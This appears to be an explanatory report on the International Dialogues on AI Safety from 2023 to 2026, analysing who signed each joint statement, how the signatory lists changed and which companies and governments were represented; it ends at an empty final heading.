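# Who signed the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

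## What are the dialogues, and what does a signature on their statements mean?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are invitation-only meetings where scientists from China and Western countries discuss how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, then agree on a joint statement about what governments and companies should do about it. Those who endorse the statement sign it. Five dialogues have taken place since October 2023, at Ditchley Park near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The statements are not binding, so their influence depends on who signed them and what a signature means.

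### Who started the series and who runs it

Four computer scientists called the first meeting, two based in North America and two in China. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, organised and facilitated the meeting. It wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* that the four aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments, and prepare cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

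Talks between governments explain the timing of the first dialogue. Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The scientists met at Ditchley Park from 18 to 20 October and published their statement on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. Because the names are similar, Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* and some other press accounts mistakenly place the first dialogue at Bletchley Park. CHAI's 2023 press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, correctly places it at Ditchley Park.

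Fynn Heide, the press contact for Ditchley, later founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF) with Conor McGurk, and SAIF has run the series since. SAIF began in 2023 as a "fiscally sponsored" project of FAR.AI, which means it operated under the legal and financial structure of an established charity. FAR.AI announced SAIF's separation in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

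The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) describes itself as a US 501(c)(3) non-profit, a tax-exempt charity. According to the IDAIS profile page, SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs, but the page does not name its donors. Local partners have co-hosted every meeting, but the announcements do not specify what each partner paid for.

### How a meeting works

Heide also co-wrote a manual for this kind of event, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which came out on the same day as the Ditchley statement. It recommended meetings of people from American and Chinese institutions, mostly with a technical background and none of them official representatives of a government. Diplomats call this track II diplomacy. Participants may have close links to their governments, but everyone understands that they speak for themselves. The manual also advised organisers to keep confidential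 who said what, split the group up when it reaches deadlock, and bring in people from third countries so that outsiders are less likely to see the event as a contest between the United States and China. It suggested that organisers consider publishing a readout afterwards, and that they might keep the guest list private or announce only some of the names.

Besides allowing frank talk, discretion can protect participants. Guest and colleagues warned that outsiders might accuse them of improper dealings with an adversary, which could damage careers, and that officials might mistake a dialogue for an unauthorised attempt at foreign policy. Their manual is general advice, not a record of the rules at any particular IDAIS meeting, but it shows what one of the series' founders considered good practice at the outset. The organisers' accounts of the meetings mostly fit that advice, except on venue.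 The manual suggested neutral ground such as Singapore or Switzerland, whereas the dialogues have alternated between Europe and China.

At three of the meetings, the scientists agreed on a statement and then presented it to policymakers. In Beijing they spent the first day discussing research agendas and possible regulation, and had agreed on a text by the end of it. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Venice the group discussed early-warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes and ways of verifying developers' claims, then presented its statement to policymakers including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. In Shanghai the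 scientists presented to senior officials and technology executives. For London, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes three days in which the participants drafted and signed the text, and mentions no presentation afterwards.

Unlike the communiqué of a government summit, these statements are finished before officials hear them, and officials do not have to accept or reject any of the text. Zhang said after Venice that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the statements in making policy and regulation, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Zhang is one of the four conveners and did not identify a particular rule in that remark.

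### The Pugwash precedent

The Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from the West and the Soviet bloc discussed nuclear weapons, are a clear precedent for the series. Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, the think tank that hosted the Venice dialogue, compares the two. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto calling on scientists from both blocs to meet, and the first conference took place in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The conferences also shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. The Beijing signatories referred to the same history when they wrote that scientific and governmental coordination had helped to avert nuclear war.

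In their manual, Guest and colleagues wrote that Soviet participants at Pugwash were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. They expected a similar imbalance between Chinese and American participants at AI dialogues, which might limit what the Chinese participants could say and affect how others interpreted them.

The parallel with Pugwash is weaker in two ways. Pugwash grew out of a manifesto that a few eminent people had already signed, while each IDAIS meeting produces a new statement with its own signatories. Gardels also bases the authority of the AI dialogues on "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside, but some of the people who signed in Beijing and Venice worked for companies that build it.

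### The five statements

The table uses the organisers' accounts for the first four meetings, with CHAI's release for the Ditchley text. For London, it uses Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which reprints the full statement in Chinese and English.

| Dialogue | Date and place | Hosts | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley ("IDAIS-Oxford") | 18–20 October 2023, Ditchley Park | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | Governments should register powerful models and be able to shut down any that cross set red lines. Leading developers should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. |
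| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | SAIF, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | No one should build AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its makers, helps to build weapons of mass destruction or conducts cyberattacks. |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | SAIF, Berggruen Institute | States should agree emergency plans, make developers show that their systems are safe, and pay for independent research into verification. |
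| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | SAIF, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Developers should test and monitor advanced models for deception. An international body should coordinate red lines that others can verify. |
| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society | SAIF, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | States should act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. A legal compact should require testing, and delayed release, of models with dangerous cyber capabilities. |

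FAR.AI dates the Venice meeting from 6 September, a day later than the organisers do.

The statements up to Shanghai build on one another. The Ditchley signatories asked for red lines, the Beijing group spelled them out, and the Venice group worked on how to enforce them. The description of AI safety as a "global public good", used in the Venice headline, was already in the Ditchley text. The London signatories instead wrote mainly about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, who they expected would gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. Their statement mentions loss of human control over AI, the central worry in Shanghai, towards the end as a future risk.

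### Signing and attending

Signatories appear to sign for themselves, as is the practice in Track II diplomacy. In the statements, they recommend measures to states and developers and promise nothing on behalf of an institution. When Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing, the newsletter AI Safety in China noted that their companies were not committing to any concrete safety measures. (The founder of the newsletter's publisher, Concordia AI, is Brian Tse, who later signed the Shanghai statement.) The lists of signatories are less clear because they print each person's post and employer without the note, common on open letters, that affiliations serve only to identify the signatory. A reader can easily take "Anthropic" or "ByteDance" under a name for the company's endorsement. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety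 as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, adds to the confusion by recording the Venice text as "enacted" on 8 September 2024, although the scientists and former officials who signed it had no power to enact anything.

A signature also doesn't prove that someone would defend every line. A joint text records what a group could accept together, and some members would ask for less if they were writing alone. The Beijing statement repeated the demand that a third of AI research spending go to safety. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI, signed it, but later that month he argued for at least 10 or 15 per cent in a discussion summarised by the newsletter AI Safety in China. Ya-Qin Zhang's own public calls also fell short of a third. The newsletter still counted these as notable positions for senior figures in Chinese AI, which seems fair.

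People could attend a dialogue without signing its statement, and the Shanghai meeting is the clearest example. The organisers named Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the event, among the prominent attendees. Zhou is not on the published list of signatories, although two of the laboratory's research scientists, Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie, are. The organisers give no reason for the omission.

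Conversely, Bengio is on the Shanghai list but may not have attended. The organisers' account of the meeting names Hinton, Yao and Russell as present, but not Bengio. Since Bengio is a convener of the series and appears in the accounts of the other four dialogues, Bengio most likely signed from elsewhere. This is not certain, because the account lists only "prominent attendees" and also omits Ya-Qin Zhang, another convener whose name is on the list. Hinton's presence in Venice is similarly uncertain. FAR.AI's announcement describes Hinton working with the others there, but the organisers' own account mentions only Bengio and Yao among the Turing Award winners.

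Signatories did not necessarily help draft the statements, either. Robinson signed the Venice statement but joined the meeting on its second day, when the scientists presented the text they had already written. Dawn Nakagawa, president of the institute that lent the building, and four SAIF staff members also signed it. Heide and Gleave have signed every statement from Ditchley to Shanghai. Because the signatories include hosts and organisers, the number of names is not a count of independent experts.

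### How far the lists can be trusted

The signatories' names for the first four dialogues come from a copy of the IDAIS dialogues page stored in March 2026. For the London dialogue, Tsinghua IIIS reproduced the list of signatories as an image and named all four conveners among them in its text.

Two of the older lists can be compared with records from the time. CHAI's October 2023 release lists the same 19 names for Ditchley as the dialogues page. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories for Beijing within weeks of the meeting, the same number as on the page. But it also mentioned "UK government officials" among them, and nobody on the page holds a British government post. Either the newsletter misdescribed someone or the list changed later while the total stayed the same.

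The job titles are much less reliable than the names, because the organisers show people's later posts and honours under earlier statements. They list Geoffrey Hinton as a Nobel laureate under the Beijing statement of March 2024, although his prize was announced seven months later. According to CHAI's release, Gillian Hadfield held a chair at the University of Toronto when the Ditchley statement came out, but the dialogues page lists her at Johns Hopkins University throughout. Heide and Elizabeth Seger were research scholars at the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023, but the page lists Heide as head of SAIF and Seger as a director at the think tank Demos.

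Some entries contain errors. Karine Perset, an official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is also listed as a professor of electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, probably through careless copying from a neighbouring entry. The AI Standards Hub lists only her OECD post. The entry for the investor Edward Tian includes a pasted error message from a browser extension.

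The organisers also contradict themselves about who signed. Their profile page, which tags each person with the statements they signed, credits McGurk with Ditchley and Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley professor Dawn Song with Venice. The dialogues page lists none of these signatures. CHAI's release confirms that the dialogues page is right about McGurk and Ditchley, which is a reason to prefer that page elsewhere. Whether Zhang signed in Venice is still unclear. A photograph shows him there with the other three conveners, so he certainly attended, and it would be odd for a founder of the series to withhold his signature without comment. It is at least as likely that the dialogues page omitted his name by mistake.

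## How did the list of signatories change from Ditchley Park to London?

Between October 2023 and July 2025 the list grew from 19 names to 32, and 58 people signed at least one of the first four statements. Thirty of them signed only one, and six signed all four. Two of those six help to organise the meetings. Much less is known about the London statement. All four conveners signed it, but the accounts from Tsinghua University's institutes don't give the total number of signatories.

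### The four lists, counted by name

The figures below come from comparing, name by name, the lists on the dialogues page of IDAIS (2025). Five people's names appear there in both orders. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, is "Yi Zeng" under the Ditchley statement and "Zeng Yi" under the next two. The lists contain 58 signatories, but counting each version of a name separately would give 63.

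| Dialogue | Signatories | Had signed before | New | From Chinese institutions | Organisers (SAIF and FAR.AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, 2023 | 19 | – | 19 | 4 | 2 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 16 | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 21 | 11 | 15 | 4 |

The Chinese column includes Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister whose entry gives no current post. The last column includes Heide at Ditchley, even though SAIF did not exist yet, because Heide was already working on the dialogue.

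Most of the growth in the number of signatories came in the first year, and part of it came from organisers signing. Excluding organisers, the four lists have 17, 22, 26 and 28 names.

After each of the first three statements, about two in five signatories did not sign the next one: eight of 19 after Ditchley, nine of 24 after Beijing and 13 of 31 after Venice. Newcomers made up more than half of the Beijing list but only about a third of the Shanghai list, which also included three people who returned after missing at least one statement.

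The venue explains much of the turnover. Nine of the 13 newcomers in Beijing came from Chinese institutions, as did eight of the 11 in Shanghai, but only four of the 15 in Venice. The number of Chinese signatories rose from four to 13 in the five months between the first two statements, probably because people in Beijing could more easily attend a meeting there, not because Chinese support had surged. The Chinese share fell again in Venice.

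Some signatories came from the local hosts. Three leaders of BAAI, which co-hosted the Beijing dialogue, signed there: Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan. In Shanghai, five signatories came from the two co-hosts. Yao, Xu Wei and He Tianxing hold posts at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But He and Lu had already signed in Venice, so hosting alone does not explain why they were on the list.

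These counts measure signatures, not attendance. Tsinghua AIR reports that more than 20 scientists and governance experts took part at Ditchley and that only some of them signed. Its account does not include the names of those who did not sign or their reasons. An earlier signatory missing from a later list may have declined to sign, missed the meeting or not been invited, and the lists alone do not show which.

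Some press reports put the number of Shanghai signatories at about 20, but the dialogues page lists 32. Leaving out the organisers would still leave 28, so that cannot fully explain the difference. The reporters may have counted only the scientists, or people may have added their names after the meeting. The list of 32 is the better basis for a count because it names everyone.

### Who signed again and again

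The six people on all four lists are Yao, Bengio, Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. The first three are conveners. Hadfield, a scholar of law and AI governance, is the only one of the six who neither called the first meeting nor helps run the series.

Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Robert Trager of Oxford joined in Beijing and also signed in Venice and Shanghai. That makes ten people who signed every statement from Beijing to Shanghai. Four of them are computer scientists (Yao, Bengio, Russell and Hinton), four work on law, policy or diplomacy (Hadfield, Xue, Trager and Fu), and two are organisers (Gleave and Heide). Governance specialists have therefore signed as consistently as computer scientists since Beijing, although the announcements usually present the statements as the work of scientists.

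Only three of these ten, Yao, Xue and Fu, are Chinese participants. The Chinese signatories changed more between meetings than the core did. Of the 25 people from Chinese institutions who signed at least once, 14 signed only one statement.

Eight people signed three of the four statements. They are the four who joined in Beijing, along with Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhang Hongjiang, Zeng Yi and Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich. Another 14 people signed two.

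### Three disputed names

The core may be slightly larger, because the tags on the organisers' profile page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, add McGurk to the Ditchley and Beijing lists, and Ya-Qin Zhang and Song to the Venice list. The tags have not been fully updated since Shanghai, for which the page marks only Fu Ying. The right-hand column below therefore combines these tags for the first three dialogues with the Shanghai list from the dialogues page.

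| | Dialogues page | With the profile page's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | 19 | 20 |
| Beijing | 24 (11 returning) | 25 (12 returning) |
| Venice | 31 (16 had signed before) | 33 (19 had signed before) |
| Shanghai | 32 | 32 |
| Signed all four | 6 | 7 |
| Signed three | 8 | 9 |
| Signed two | 14 | 13 |
| Signed one | 30 | 29 |
| Different people | 58 | 58 |

The total stays at 58 because all three people are on at least one undisputed list. The main difference is that, if Zhang signed in Venice, all four conveners signed every statement up to Shanghai, and the group of constant signatories has two members from China instead of one.

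The evidence is not equally strong in all three cases. For Ditchley, a footnote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, supports CHAI's original list of 19 names, which leaves McGurk out. McGurk helped to develop the first dialogue, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, which may be why whoever tagged the profiles marked McGurk as a signatory. For Beijing, the newsletter's count of 24, made soon after the meeting, also fits a list without McGurk.

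It is harder to tell whether Zhang signed the Venice letter. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) names Zhang, who heads the institute, among the scientists who met in Venice. But it includes no list of signatories, and its text repeats the organisers' announcement almost word for word, so it adds little independent evidence. Futurism, a technology news site, mentioned Zhang and Hinton together when it introduced the letter's signatories. That suggests its reporter saw Zhang's name on the list, though the reporter might also have taken it from the announcement. The same sentence calls Hinton a "Turing Institute computer scientist", apparently confusing a British research institute with the Turing Award, so the article is not reliable on details.

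The tag is the only evidence for Song. The organisers' account of Venice does not mention Song, but it names only a few of those present. Most plausibly, Zhang signed and the other additions are mistakes. If so, Venice would have had 32 signatories, and seven people would have signed all four statements. This evidence is not firm enough to replace the dialogues page as the basis for the counts.

### The Turing Award winners

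Three signatories hold the Turing Award. Yao won the 2000 award for work on the theory of computation. He studied how a short random input can produce a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random one (pseudorandom number generation), and how much information two parties must exchange to solve a problem together (communication complexity). Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 award with Yann LeCun for the advances that made deep neural networks, the basis of current AI systems, work in practice.

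The awards therefore give the statements different kinds of authority. Hinton and Bengio helped create the technology whose risks the statements describe. Yao won for work in theory and cryptography. Yao's authority in this group comes at least as much from a position in Chinese computer science, as dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI.

Two Turing Award winners, Yao and Bengio, signed at Ditchley. Hinton also signed in Beijing, which brought the number to three, and it stayed at three in Venice and Shanghai.

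### Alignment researchers and other academics

Four of the university scientists work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, founded CHAI to study alignment. Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto studies how neural networks learn, including how training data shape their behavior. Yang Yaodong heads an alignment laboratory at Peking University.

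Of the four, only Russell signed every statement. Grosse signed only at Ditchley, Hadfield-Menell at Ditchley and in Beijing, and Yang in Beijing and Venice. None of those three signed in Shanghai, although that meeting dealt with AI systems that deceive their developers, a central problem in alignment. Other technical researchers signed there, including Pan Xudong of Fudan University and Sam Bowman of New York University and Anthropic.

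Other academics came from neighbouring fields. Song, a Berkeley professor who signed the first two statements, is according to Tsinghua AIR the most cited scholar in AI security and privacy. Ed Felten, who signed at Ditchley, held a chair in computer science and public affairs at Princeton. Yang-Hui He, a mathematician at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, also signed there, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord signed in Beijing.

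More governance scholars signed after the first meeting. Xue, who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, joined Hadfield in Beijing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, and Gao Qiqi, a professor of international relations at Fudan, joined the list in Shanghai.

Six signatories came from Tsinghua, more than from any other university and a quarter of all those from Chinese institutions. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed at Ditchley, Xue joined them in Beijing, He Tianxing and Tang Jie first signed in Venice, and Xu Wei first signed in Shanghai. Xu and He both work at the Tsinghua institute that Yao leads and at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is also dean. Counting each of their signatures as a separate sign of Chinese scientific opinion would overstate how widely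 the statements had spread.

Any exact figure for the academic share of each list would depend heavily on how one classified some of the signatories. Bowman and Tang hold university posts alongside company jobs, and the page also lists Mary Robinson as an adjunct professor. Fu Ying, Dan Baer, Benjamin Prud'homme and Maria Eitel have no post beside their names on the Shanghai list.

### Junior researchers and the organisers' staff

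The signatories vary in seniority, though the prominence of Hinton and Bengio can hide this. Chen Xin was a doctoral student at ETH Zurich when the Ditchley statement came out, and has signed three statements, as many as Hinton. Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, research scientists at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, signed in Venice. Lu signed again in Shanghai, along with a colleague, Fu Jie.

An early-career researcher's signature does little to persuade a minister, but it may matter more for whether work on AI safety continues after the senior figures retire. It is also weaker evidence of independent agreement, because early-career signatories have more to gain from appearing beside famous colleagues, and some depend on senior people at their institutions.

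The organisers' staff make up a small part of the later lists. Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan, both policy researchers at SAIF, signed in Venice and Shanghai. With Heide, McGurk and Gleave, they were five of the 31 signatories in Venice. Three of the 15 new signatories there came from SAIF. McGurk did not sign in Shanghai, so the organisers' staff were four of the 32 signatories at that meeting.

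### Who left and who came back

Eight of the Ditchley signatories did not sign in Beijing: Felten, Grosse, Yang-Hui He, Chen, Max Tegmark, Elizabeth Seger, Sana Khareghani and Karine Perset. Chen signed again in Venice. Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, signed again in Shanghai after missing two statements. The other six signed none of the later statements up to Shanghai. Three of them, Seger, Khareghani and He, worked in Britain, where the first meeting took place.

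Song, Hadfield-Menell, Ord, Huang and four Chinese business figures signed the Beijing statement but not the Venice one. One of the business figures, Tian Tian, who heads the AI company RealAI, signed again in Shanghai. Ya-Qin Zhang is the ninth Beijing signatory missing from the Venice list, if the dialogues page is right.

The largest group of signatories dropped off the list between Venice and Shanghai. Zhang Hongjiang and Zeng Yi signed the first three statements but not the fourth. Wang Zhongyuan also did not sign the Shanghai statement, so its list has nobody from BAAI. Also missing are both signatories from Singapore, Kwok-Yan Lam and Ong Chen Hui, along with Robinson and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

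These absences, particularly those of Zhang Hongjiang and Zeng, do not necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. The organisers have not publicly said that either man withdrew support, and the meetings are by invitation. Tegmark returned after missing two statements, so his absence had not meant a break with the group.

### The London list

Tsinghua IIIS reported in June 2026 that all four conveners signed in London. Yao, Bengio and Russell have therefore signed all five statements. Ya-Qin Zhang has too, if his signature on the Venice statement is genuine.

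Beyond those four, the published accounts do not show who else signed. The text from Tsinghua IIIS mentions only "numerous other prominent AI researchers", and Tsinghua AIR left the signatories out of its reprint of the statement. Neither gives a number, so the table of counts has no row for London.

The signatories also cannot be inferred from who organised the meeting. Heide runs SAIF and Trager directs the Oxford initiative that co-hosted, so both would be natural signatories, but Zhou Bowen's laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue and Zhou is not on that list. The group photograph from London shows only who attended.

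The London statement contains the sentence "We have warned of exactly this dynamic", which presents its signatories as a continuing group. That is accurate for the conveners. How accurate it is for the other signatories depends on how many of them were new. In Shanghai, about one in three signatories were new.

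## Which companies and governments were represented, and who was missing?

Only five people who worked for developers of general AI models signed any of the first four statements. Four came from Chinese companies and one, Sam Bowman, from the American company Anthropic. No head of a Western frontier developer signed. Several former officials and employees of public agencies signed, but no serving minister or diplomat did. For the London meeting, Tsinghua IIIS names only the four conveners, so the counts and absences in this section cover the meetings from Ditchley to Shanghai.

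### Company signatories

The employers in this table come from IDAIS. The middle column covers people employed by companies that train general models, and the right-hand column covers other business ties, past or present.

| Dialogue | Worked for a model developer | Other business ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | None | Dawn Song (Oasis Lab), Ya-Qin Zhang (formerly Baidu) |
| Beijing | Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI), Li Hang (ByteDance) | Tian Tian (RealAI), Edward Tian (China Broadband Capital, AsiaInfo), Song, Ya-Qin Zhang |
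| Venice | Tang Jie (Zhipu AI), Sam Bowman (Anthropic) | None |
| Shanghai | Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Bowman | Tian Tian (RealAI), Dan Hendrycks (adviser to xAI and Scale AI), Ya-Qin Zhang |

Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM language models and is the only developer with two signatories. Zhang Peng, its chief executive, signed in Beijing, and Tang Jie, its chief scientist, signed in Venice six months later. Tang is also a professor at Tsinghua. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, the list for a later public appeal, describes Tang as the founder of Z.ai, and Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, calls him a co-founder. Neither Tang nor Zhang signed in Shanghai.

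The other two Chinese developers had one signatory each. Li Hang was head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is by far the largest company on the lists. Zhu Yibo co-founded StepFun, a Shanghai start-up that trains models to handle text, images and sound. Tian Tian's company, RealAI, differs from the developers because it mainly sells tools for securing AI systems. Its chief executive therefore has a commercial interest in stricter safety requirements, which the developers would have to meet.

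On the Western side, Bowman signed in Venice and Shanghai as a "member of technical staff" at Anthropic, the company's general title for researchers and engineers. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, signed in Shanghai. The list also shows Hendrycks as an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and to Scale AI, which supplies training data to model developers. Advisers don't run companies, so these roles don't make Hendrycks a representative of either.

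Roger Grosse may have been an earlier link to Anthropic. Grosse was the lead author of a study on tracing a model's answers back to its training data, which Anthropic published in August 2023, two months before the Ditchley dialogue. But IDAIS lists Grosse only at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and working on a joint study does not prove that Grosse was employed by Anthropic. If Grosse was on Anthropic's staff that October, the company had a signatory at every dialogue from Ditchley to Shanghai except Beijing.

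The Chinese company signatories were much more senior than the Western ones. The Chinese signatories were a chief executive, a founder who was also chief scientist, a co-founder and a head of research. People in these positions can move money into safety work or hold back a release, while a staff researcher usually has to persuade someone else to do it. The statements therefore had more direct support inside Zhipu than inside any American developer, at least in 2024.

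No source explains this imbalance. The heads of three Western companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in May 2023, but that statement was a single sentence with no specific demands on companies. The one-third spending demand in the Ditchley and Beijing texts is much harder for an executive to endorse. Yet Zhang Peng and Li Hang signed in Beijing, so the spending demand cannot be the whole explanation.

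Company signatures would have been especially informative in London. The statement, which Tsinghua AIR reprints, says that delaying a release is particularly important for "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run a copy and the developer cannot recall it. The signatories also want these developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. Both proposals would directly affect Zhipu and StepFun, which publish model weights. The accounts of the meeting do not show whether anyone from either company signed.

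### Institutes between science and the state

Eight of the 25 signatories from Chinese institutions worked at BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, twice as many as worked for Chinese model developers. All three bodies have state backing, but they do different work, and their signatories held very different positions.

BAAI is a non-profit research institute that trains its own models and has support from the Beijing city government. Its three signatories were Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman; Huang Tiejun, the chairman; and Wang Zhongyuan, the director. Huang is also a professor at Peking University, and Zhang is a foreign member of the US National Academy of Engineering, so both had academic standing apart from the institute.

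The Shanghai AI Laboratory also trains large models and studies their safety, but its three signatories were research scientists: Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao and Fu Jie. Its director, Zhou Bowen, did not sign the Shanghai statement, so it is unclear whether the laboratory's leadership endorsed it.

CAICT is closer to government than either of them. It does policy research and testing and helps write standards for China's industry ministry. Wei Kai, the director of its AI institute, signed in Shanghai with a colleague, Hu Naying. Both chair groups in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of Chinese AI companies and research bodies. IDAIS describes Hu as a "senior business executive", an odd title at a public research institute and possibly a loose translation from Chinese.

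According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Wei has since become one of four vice-chairs of what appears to be China's national group for AI safety standards, which Zhou chairs. The other three vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for it to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

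Two participants in the Shanghai dialogue have a direct part in writing Chinese standards. Both men already led institutes that work on AI testing, so a government looking for people to run a standards group would probably have considered them anyway. Their role therefore does not show that the dialogue shaped the standards.

International meetings may still have helped people like Wei and Zhou at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. It found that AI safety gained legitimacy as a possible policy priority in China when senior Chinese figures took part in international forums and publications, such as the Bletchley summit and the Center for AI Safety's statement. The dialogues could plausibly have had the same effect, although Carnegie is not entirely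 detached, because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, its president at the time, had signed the Venice statement.

### Former officials and people in public posts

IDAIS gives job titles without dates, so the dates of office in the table come from the public record. "In post" means the person held the role when signing.

| Person | Signed | Public role | Status when signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sana Khareghani | Ditchley | Head of the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence | Former |
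| Ed Felten | Ditchley | Deputy US chief technology officer, 2015–2017; member of a US privacy oversight board until January 2025 | In post on the board |
| Karine Perset | Ditchley | OECD official working on AI policy | In post |
| Fu Ying | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Chinese vice foreign minister until 2013 | Former |
| Kwok-Yan Lam | Beijing, Venice | Head of Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | In post |
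| Mary Robinson | Venice | President of Ireland, 1990–1997; UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, 1997–2002 | Former |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Venice | Justice of the California Supreme Court, 2015–2021 | Former |
| Dan Baer | Venice, Shanghai | Probably the US ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), 2013–2017 | Former |
| Ong Chen Hui | Venice | Assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) | In post |

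Baer's entry lists no post, but the signatory is probably the former ambassador of that name who worked at the Carnegie Endowment, because Carnegie's president also signed in Venice. IDAIS also lists no posts for Benjamin Prud'homme or Maria Eitel, so a complete count of people with government experience might be slightly higher.

Felten is the only American on the lists who held a federal post when signing. Felten served part-time on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US counter-terrorism programmes and does not make AI policy. The Ditchley list shows only Felten's Princeton posts. The signature does not represent American government support, but it would also be inaccurate to call Felten simply a former official.

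Only Singapore's government had agency staff on the lists whose jobs dealt directly with AI safety. Ong's employer, IMDA, regulates media and telecommunications and promotes the country's digital industry. Lam's Digital Trust Centre became Singapore's AI safety institute in May 2024, two months after the Beijing dialogue, so IDAIS added Lam's institute title to the Beijing statement later. Lam held that title when signing in Venice.

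Perset worked for the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. As an international civil servant, Perset could not commit the member states to anything. Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed in Venice, chaired the European committee that drafts technical standards for AI. Hallensleben is hard to classify in the table because the committee belongs to independent standards organisations but its work supports European Union law.

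Of the five former officials, Fu and Baer had worked in diplomacy, Robinson had been a head of state, and Cuéllar had been a judge. Khareghani, the most specialised, had run a government office for AI.

This mix fits the track II model that Guest and colleagues recommended. Fu could explain how Chinese diplomats might react to a proposal without speaking for the foreign ministry. But former officials' signatures reveal little about what governments would accept, and no serving AI policymaker from the Chinese, American or British government was on any of the four lists.

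### Who was missing

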